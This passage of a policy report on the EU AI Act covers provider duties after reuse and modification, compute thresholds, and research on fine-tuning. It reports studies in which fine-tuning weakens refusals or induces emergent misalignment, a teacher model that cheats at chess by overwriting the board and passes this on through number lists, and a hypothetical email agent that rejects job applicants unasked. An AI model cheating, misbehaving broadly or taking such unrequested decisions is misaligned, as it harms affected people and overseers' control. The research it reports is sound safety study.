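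The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A change to a high-risk system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new assessment. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, companies do not have to repeat tests on parts that the change does not affect.

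In one of CERRE's invented examples, a retailer buys a high-risk tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the tool to decide which existing staff to promote, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's assessment did not cover these changes, they would likely be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. The smaller changes in the table are harder to judge.

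| Change to the tool | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | The assessment covered only entry-level jobs | The tool still ranks outside applicants, with no new data or features |
| The retailer regularly retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The new data are of the same kind as the old |
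| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor provides settings for doing this |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Accuracy changes significantly | The vendor may have planned for the update in its first assessment |

Whether an update requires a new assessment depends heavily on what the vendor foresaw. A vendor that describes many possible updates in its first assessment can make them later without a new one, and the Act explicitly allows this for systems that keep learning after sale. This encourages vendors to plan for changes to their product, but it also encourages vague descriptions that cover almost anything. Many small updates could also add up to a very different system without any one of them being substantial. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically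 checking the combined effect of updates, but concedes that this would add to companies' work.

### A CV-ranking tool made from a general assistant

In CERRE's clearest example of a changed purpose, a company licenses a general-purpose chat assistant that is not high-risk and writes software that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully worded prompt. The assistant returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each candidate.

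The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a purpose on the Annex III list, even though it has not changed the assistant's weights. The filter in Article 6(3) would almost certainly not exempt the system, because ranking candidates on their skills and experience is profiling. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes a tactic in which a company steers a system with prompts and then denies having modified it. That tactic would not work here, because the company's duties follow from what it uses the assistant for.

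The tier was right when the assistant's provider set it, but it no longer fits how the company uses the assistant. The Act works well here because one company deliberately built something with an obvious purpose. The company knows it is screening applicants, and its software and prompt would be good evidence if a regulator asked.

### HR staff who use the assistant on their own

Suppose a company licenses the same assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts. Some also ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees.

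CERRE considers it unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Nobody at the company decided to use AI in hiring, and a person still ranks the applicants. But a hurried recruiter may read only the summary, and an applicant could lose an interview because the summary left out a relevant job. A comparison table is even closer to a ranking, especially if it puts the strongest candidate at the top.

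The filter might cover the summaries as preparation for a human assessment. It is less likely to cover the comparisons, because comparing people's skills and experience looks like profiling. The company might therefore become a provider through what three people in HR typed. It would have no conformity assessment or documentation, and it might not know that it needed them.

A similar problem arises at a university where teaching staff use the assistant to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' work by hand. Evaluating students' learning is a listed use, and the assistant's model answers may still influence how many points a student gets for an unusual solution.

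### A hospital where one update affects other systems

In CERRE's hospital example, four AI systems from different vendors pass information to each other:

- A risk score estimates each patient's chance of dying or having a major complication within 30 days of surgery.
- An anaesthesia adviser suggests drug doses and is more cautious with patients who have a high risk score.
- A ward monitor watches patients after surgery. It raises the alarm sooner for patients with a high risk score and later for those with a low one, so that nurses get fewer false alarms.
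- A bed planner uses the ward monitor's output to help decide who needs intensive care and who can go home.

The vendor of the risk score then retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor planned for this update in its first assessment, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward monitor may get worse, even though nobody has changed it.

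Suppose the ward monitor treats anyone with a score above 10% as high-risk, and the update lowers an 82-year-old woman's score from 12% to 8%. Before the update, a small change in her blood pressure would have set off the alarm. Now it takes a larger change. The new score may be the better estimate of her risk, but the vendor tuned the alarm settings for low-risk patients on people whom the old score rated as low-risk, and few of them were 82.

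The fault here is in the assessments, not the tier. All four systems were high-risk from the start, but each vendor checked only its own product and nobody checked the combination. Article 25 applies to a party that has modified a system, but the only vendor that changed anything did so within its approved plan.

The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. The ward monitor's vendor might notice that the monitor was missing more patients whose condition got worse, but only after those patients had gone without a timely alarm. The vendor also might not know that another company had updated the risk score.

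### Agents that enter high-risk uses by themselves

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of steps, often by operating other software. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of emails. The agent finds 60 job applications among them, ranks the applicants, invites five to interview and rejects the rest.

The agent has done what a high-risk recruitment tool does, but nobody set it up as one. CERRE argues that Article 25 is not well suited to this, because it assumes that a person or company changes a system's purpose. The manager only asked for a tidy inbox. The agent's provider did not intend it for recruitment, and may have ruled that out.

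The Commission's draft guidelines partly address the problem. They extend one of their principles to connected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft's approach to broad marketing, an agent whose provider markets it for any office task would also be high-risk from the start.

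An agent whose provider has consistently excluded recruitment is the harder case, because the agent can still do recruitment work in seconds. A human buyer can at least learn from a written exclusion what not to do. For agents, it would make more sense to accept an exclusion only if the provider has also tried to stop the agent from acting on job applications.

### Too little reuse covered, or too many users?

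The examples support two opposite criticisms of the Act. One is that it misses harmful reuse. In the hospital example, perhaps no one has to reassess anything. The office assistant can gradually come to be used for hiring without anyone noticing, yet the Act depends on the user to recognise that the purpose has changed.

The Act is particularly weak on reused outputs, such as the chatbot's notes. If the bank feeds the notes into its own credit scoring system, that system is high-risk whatever the chatbot's tier. If loan officers read the notes and make the decisions themselves, the bank may have no AI system whose declared purpose is lending. Treating the chatbot as high-risk would then require arguing that the bank changed its purpose by using its notes for lending decisions. A regulator might accept this argument, but the text of Article 25 does not settle it.

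The other criticism is that the Act could turn ordinary users into providers. CERRE warns that this could happen to many companies and universities if the threshold for what counts as a changed purpose is low, which would conflict with the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. An employer that needed a full conformity assessment because its staff used an AI assistant to summarise CVs might ban the assistant or, more likely, ignore the rule.

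The research series that includes the paper received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that sell general-purpose assistants would benefit from a high threshold, because customers are less likely to buy if they might become providers. This interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but the warning is plausible, and the paper also describes most of the gaps above. All its examples are hypothetical, and the high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody knows how many companies either problem will affect.

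Moving the threshold would help with one criticism but make the other worse. CERRE also discusses a test based on how much the assistant contributes to the decision. This would at least separate a summary that a recruiter checks against the CV from a comparison that decides who gets an interview, but it would be hard to enforce because employers rarely record how carefully anyone read a summary.

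### Research and testing

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers AI systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions.

If the university team that trained a model on 200,000 patient records worked in the EU, Article 2(6) would exempt the model as long as people used it only for research. If a hospital then used it to choose patients for a care programme, the exemption would end and someone would have to classify the system for that use. This is stricter than the Common Rule, under which the hospital's decision would not trigger a new review. But under the exemption, the team need not prepare documents for later users, so the hospital might have to assess a model that nobody had documented for the purpose.

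The line between testing and selling is harder to draw. Developers put unreleased models on public websites where volunteers compare the models' answers. They also move some users of an existing product to a new version without a general launch, or give some business customers early access. Under the Act, each of these practices could count as development, real-world testing or a release.

For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows real-world tests if the provider has a testing plan, registers the test, accepts supervision and gets participants' informed consent. General-purpose models have no equivalent route. If regulators read the exemption strictly, a developer might have to meet all its obligations before showing a model to volunteers. If they read it loosely, a developer could call a launch a test. A system that its provider has rated as low-risk under the Article 6(3) filter does not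 need to follow Article 60.

EOC's page reports that companies and researchers have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions, especially for pre-clinical research and product development.

### Correcting a rating and extending the list

If a provider has wrongly used the Article 6(3) filter, Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale) evaluate the system, decide that it is high-risk, and require the provider to bring it into line with the rules. This corrects a tier that was wrong from the start. But the authority must first suspect a mistake, which may be harder now that the database entry no longer summarises the provider's reasons.

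Reusing a system can also change who supervises it. Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has supervised most systems that run on a general-purpose model made by the same company as the system. So it would usually supervise a developer's own chat assistant, while a national authority would supervise another company that had turned the assistant into a CV-ranking tool. A national authority that suspects a breach by the developer can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

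Article 80 does not help if a harmful use is missing from Annex III. The Commission must review that list every year and can add uses without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council can block an addition. A new use has to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already there. Adding a ninth area would require amending the Act. The Commission can also remove uses from the list and change the conditions of the Article 6(3) filter, so it can lower a system's tier as well as raise it.

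### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The 2026 amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, a company that turns a chat assistant into a CV-ranking tool has no high-risk duties under the Act, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

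Lawmakers blamed the delay mainly on missing technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Parliament briefing on the Act reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. According to IAPP, the Commission's late guidelines were also a key factor, and more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

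The same briefing gives 29 May 2026 as the date lawmakers adopted the amendment, but the text in the Official Journal, the EU's official record, shows that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Journal on 24 July.

High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates do not have to meet the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully sold copy is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

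This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027, and it leaves unclear whether a reused system needs an assessment. An employer could take a tool first sold in 2027 to rank job applicants and use it in 2029 to help choose whom to promote, without changing its design. The rules on substantial modification suggest that the new purpose makes the tool a new system, which would need an assessment. But the exemption for older systems refers only to changes in design, so the employer could argue that the tool doesn't need one.

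## What fine-tuning and reused outputs do to a model: the experiments

The company that built a CV-ranking tool from a chat assistant gave the assistant a new purpose but left its weights alone. Many companies also change the weights, and the model may then behave differently from the one its original provider tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a downstream modifier, meaning someone other than the original provider who changes a model, can raise its risk by making it more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and can do either by accident.

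### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether this safety training still works after a customer with no bad intentions trains the model further.

The researchers used Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune but not download. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They trained each model on the data for one pass. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 categories that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful.

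After training on Alpaca, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect, raising the share from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Qi's team suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training a model to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca cut the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better. People who set out to remove a model's safeguards can do far more damage.

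The fine-tuning took very little compute. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained small models from Meta and Mistral on a version of Dolly without safety-related questions, which has 14,624 instruction-and-answer pairs. If a pair averages 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), one pass covers about 4.4 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. At the same compute per token, the fine-tuning took about two millionths of the original compute. EU rules treat a modified model as new when the modification uses one-third of the original compute, roughly 150,000 times more.

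The effect persists in newer models, but its size varies widely. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They used LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added numbers. The table gives the average share of harmful requests each model refused across seven test sets, and the change in percentage points after one pass through the data.

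| Model | Refused before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code hardly affected Qwen but left the smaller Llama model refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests. A modifier therefore cannot predict how far refusals will fall from the type of data alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences are unreliable. The team works for Lexsi Labs, which publishes SafeTune, a software library for repairing such models.

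The same team fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. On general safety tests, refusals fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, which a bank might well accept. The assistant already did badly on prompts that tried to get it to break fair-lending rules, and fine-tuning made it worse. Refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages all match whole numbers out of 24, so that test may have been very small.

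Seth's team found that maths training did little harm, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B is also in the table, with a fall of just 2.8 points. The training recipe and the choice of test therefore matter as well as the data.

Results for medical models are also mixed. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and the medical version did worse on every safety-relevant measure. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant difference. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often than their counterparts.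 Some of these models' developers may have added their own safety training, which most experiments deliberately leave out.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes a model less safe simply by damaging it, as any change of the same size to its weights might. A harmless fine-tune raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as scored by an automated judge, by 14.1 points. Two random changes of the same size moved the rate by 0.3 points, one up and one down. In a separate run, the rate rose by 4.5 points even though the model got better at summarising news, the task it was being trained on.

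### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model with weaker refusals helps people who ask for something harmful. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives harmful answers to harmless questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nature published their study in January 2026.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the original experiment, in which Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another model judge the replies. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although its fine-tuning data contained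 only coding examples.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misbehaviour. Betley's team concluded that the model had learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

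The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. A bank that trained an AI adviser on years of its own poor recommendations could therefore get a model that also behaves badly outside finance, though no one has reported such a case.

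Real training data would usually contain only some bad examples. Dubiński's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned.

The researchers then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, telling the model to write its answers as Python code. The questions stayed the same, but the format now resembled the training data. When insecure code made up only 20% of that data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

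The team found the same pattern with 6,000 recipes they wrote, in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. Fish dishes made up 20% of one training set. GPT-4o fine-tuned on that set gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The model would have passed a safety test that had no questions about fish.

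Further training on good data reduces the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that small amounts of harmless data could reverse it. In *Conditional misalignment*, training GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code reduced its misaligned answers to about 0.1% on the standard questions. With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never seen the insecure code, so a small effect remained that the standard questions alone would barely have revealed.

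One explanation for this effect is that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona", a pattern of internal activity that the model had already learned from text about unpleasant characters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking such a pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same kind left the rate at 27.5%. A modifier would need the weights and some expertise to do this, so for now the method is more useful for explaining the effect than for preventing it.

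*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison so far. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to discrimination. They excluded test items from the same field as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

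Because models start from different levels, the team measured how much of the remaining room for misbehaviour the fine-tuning used up:

Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceives users in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 70% after, the shift is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means misbehaviour in every answer.

Averaged over the datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma and Qwen are the newest models in the study, so their low averages are encouraging, but Gemma's shift for deception alone was 0.425, and Qwen's result may reflect the method, because LoRA reached only part of that model's unusual architecture. Ministral also got worse at ordinary tests, so some of its large shift may be general damage.

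After fine-tuning on the insecure code that started this research, these eight models gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions (an average rate of 0.00), but discrimination still rose. A modifier who relied on those questions would miss that increase.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking outputs

In the hospital chain, one system's outputs misled other systems that read them. Outputs can also change a model that trains on them. Companies often train a cheap "student" model on the answers of a better "teacher". In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could pick up the teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

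van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then removed any output that contained something other than properly formatted numbers, kept 10,000 lists, and fine-tuned a student on them. The student started as a copy of the same model that had served as the teacher. A control student trained on lists from a teacher with no special preference.

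The effect appeared again, and it was stronger for politicians than for animals. After the control training, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Trump, it named him in about 78%. But Ministral-8B showed almost no effect, and for some animals Qwen became less likely to name the target animal.

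This is a problem for any rule that rates a dataset by its contents. A list of numbers contains no personal information or harmful text, so it would pass the checks in ethics review and data protection law. Van der Weijden's team trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the biased lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. If the rules told an assessor to look only at a dataset's contents, they would exclude this harm. If the assessor could have found out that the teacher had a dangerous trait, the rating would be wrong from the start.

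Whether a trait passes through training data seems to depend on which model produced the data. Cloud's team found that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that no preference passed in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight model, in tests with three animals. A company that trains its own model on a competitor's outputs is therefore probably safer from this effect than one that trains a new version of its model on the old version's outputs. That protection is not certain, because *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified version of the effect that works whichever model produced the data.

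Most early experiments involved harmless preferences for animals. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more worrying traits. It used a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the board. Students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students also received the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Someone who only collects published outputs would not normally have these, so the result may overstate the danger of ordinary reuse.

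In another test, which used plain text, the team trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a second version of the experiment. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%.

A model can pass on a trait through numerical scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model trained only on its own writing, which was scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference in some settings but not in others. Companies often use one model to grade another's answers, and few people would consider the grades risky data.

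The effect may be easy to avoid. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original team also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning method, so Nief's team could not check whether the same explanation applies there.

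Ordinary synthetic data, which is training data written by a model, does not seem to be a problem in itself. In each of these studies, the researchers first gave the teacher an unusual trait, and students trained on an unaltered teacher's outputs generally did not acquire it. The risk is greatest when a company makes many generations of one model and an early version had an unnoticed fault.

### Cheap gains in ability

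Fine-tuning can also make a model better at something, which is usually the purpose. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to express such gains in terms of compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the training compute an unimproved model would have needed to reach the same score, divided by the training compute its developer used. A gain of 5 means the improvement raised the score on that test as much as five times the original training compute would have.

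They calculated the gains from published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Four of the techniques show how little the gain is related to the compute used.

| Technique | One-time cost, as a share of original training compute | Estimated gain | Cost of running the model |
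|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | About 0.1% | More than 20 on factual, maths and date questions | Unchanged |
| Training a model to use a web browser | About 0.01% | More than 13 on one question-answering test | Unchanged |
| Training a checker to choose the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | More than 26 on a maths test | 200 times higher |
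| Asking a model to reason step by step | None | More than 9 on many tests | 10 times higher |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. A customer then fine-tunes it with 1% as much compute, 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and achieves a gain of 5. On that test the model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. But the fine-tuning used only about 3% of the compute that would count as making a new model, which is one-third of the original training compute.

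The example overstates the technique's benefit, because original training usually improves a model at everything, while these techniques often help with only one kind of task. Davidson's team had little confidence in any single estimate, and most of the estimates are lower bounds. The figures also come from models that are several generations old. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products, so a customer who applies them again may gain much less.

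Newer measurements show that modest amounts of data still produce large gains on narrow tasks. *Beyond Owls* made its letter-counting teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. Two passes through 39,600 examples raised the model's accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. At about 100 tokens per example, the two passes used about 8 million tokens, less than twice the estimate for Dolly above.

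In the same study, the researchers taught the model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a task it could not have seen before. At first, only 3 of its 3,000 answers had the right format. After five passes through 50,000 examples, its predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the correct answers. Nobody has worked out how much original training would have had the same effect as either fine-tune. Counting letters is also a harmless skill, and the same amount of data on a harmful one might achieve less, particularly if good examples are hard to find.

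### How far the results carry

Nearly all of these experiments measure what a model writes in reply to test prompts. Most users of a CV-ranking tool will never ask it for help with a crime, so weaker refusals might do no harm there. General prompts can also miss a fault that matters a great deal in one trade, as the credit-risk assistant shows.

The graders are usually other models. Domingues and colleagues note that the measured rate of misalignment can shift when researchers change the judge or the scoring threshold, and in their own study only one person checked the judges' scores. Results also vary by test set. One medical model in Seth and colleagues' study refused 79.5% of the harmful requests on one test and 22.1% on another, so a modifier could choose to report only the higher rate.

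Most of the models are small, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much stronger, but van der Weijden's team reports that OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the early studies used. None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. Domingues's two newest models had the lowest scores, so newer models may be more robust, but two models are too few to show a trend.

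Later training can often repair the damage. After training on code cut a Llama model's refusal rate to 13.6%, Seth's team used one repair method to raise it to 99.1%. A model with a high refusal rate may also refuse harmless requests, which that average does not count. Another repair method reduced a larger Llama model's score on school maths problems to zero.

A repair may also work only on the questions someone thought to ask, as the fish recipes suggest. The modifier is usually best placed to test and repair the model, because it has the changed version and knows what went into it, while the original provider may never see either.

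## Compute thresholds: when a modified model counts as a new one

The EU's rules on general-purpose models rarely require a company that fine-tunes someone else's model to test the result. Whether they do depends mostly on how much compute the fine-tuning used.

### Two thresholds for general-purpose models

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by what it can do, which is hard to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a rough numerical test. The Commission will usually treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written description. This threshold was still in place in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

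Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (weights) on a large amount of data. The Commission looked at eight models of roughly that size, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Training compute alone doesn't determine whether a model counts as a GPAI model. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold can be one. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

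Providers of these models must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. None of these duties requires a provider to test whether the model is safe.

Safety duties start at the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

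Providers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not a reason to leave the tier.

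### A third of the original compute

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a GPAI model becomes a provider. According to the Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

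For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model is general-purpose but well below the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier would become a provider above 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If a hospital fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of its own notes, each pass through them uses 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP, so it would take 500,000 passes to reach 2.4 × 10^23.

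The result for the hospital would be the same with a bigger or smaller model. The table assumes that each developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Original training (FLOP) | One-third line (FLOP) | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 5 trillion |
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^17 | 5 trillion |
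| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 5 trillion |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 5 trillion |

The number of parameters appears in both the original training and the modification, so it cancels out:

6 × P × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × P × original tokens

becomes

new tokens > ⅓ × original tokens.

A modifier becomes a provider by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is five trillion, two and a half times what Meta used to train Llama 2 from scratch. A company might reach that threshold by continuing a model's general training, perhaps to teach it several new languages, but not by ordinary fine-tuning.

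Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes one-third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. These figures are nearly always lower than the cutoff based on the original model's actual compute, so the modifier usually faces a stricter test. Even under this test, the hospital would need to train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 690 billion tokens to become its provider.

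If a modifier of an ordinary GPAI model exceeds the compute threshold, it needs to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

It isn't always clear who has modified a model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the customer supplies the data but never holds the weights. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

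### Why the Commission set the line so high

The European Commission did not want every company that adapts a model to become a provider, and according to its FAQ this should happen only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines borrow from the EU's general product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission expects a modification above the compute threshold to involve a lot of new data, which makes the copyright duties relevant. It also thinks the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

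This last reason suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications and cover them in its risk assessment. But only providers of systemic-risk models must make this assessment. If someone makes a small change to an ordinary GPAI model, the Act's rules on models may not require anyone to consider its effects.

The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat people equally whether they modify small or large models. Under a fixed threshold, fine-tuning on the same data could make a company a provider if it chose a 400-billion-parameter model, but not if it chose one with 8 billion.

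The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present. It calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", expects modifiers to use more compute in future, and may revise the rule as the technology changes. This is a reasonable start, since a rule that covers few modifications imposes little burden while regulators learn how people modify models. They have had little time to learn. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers.

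### Small changes and changes that add up

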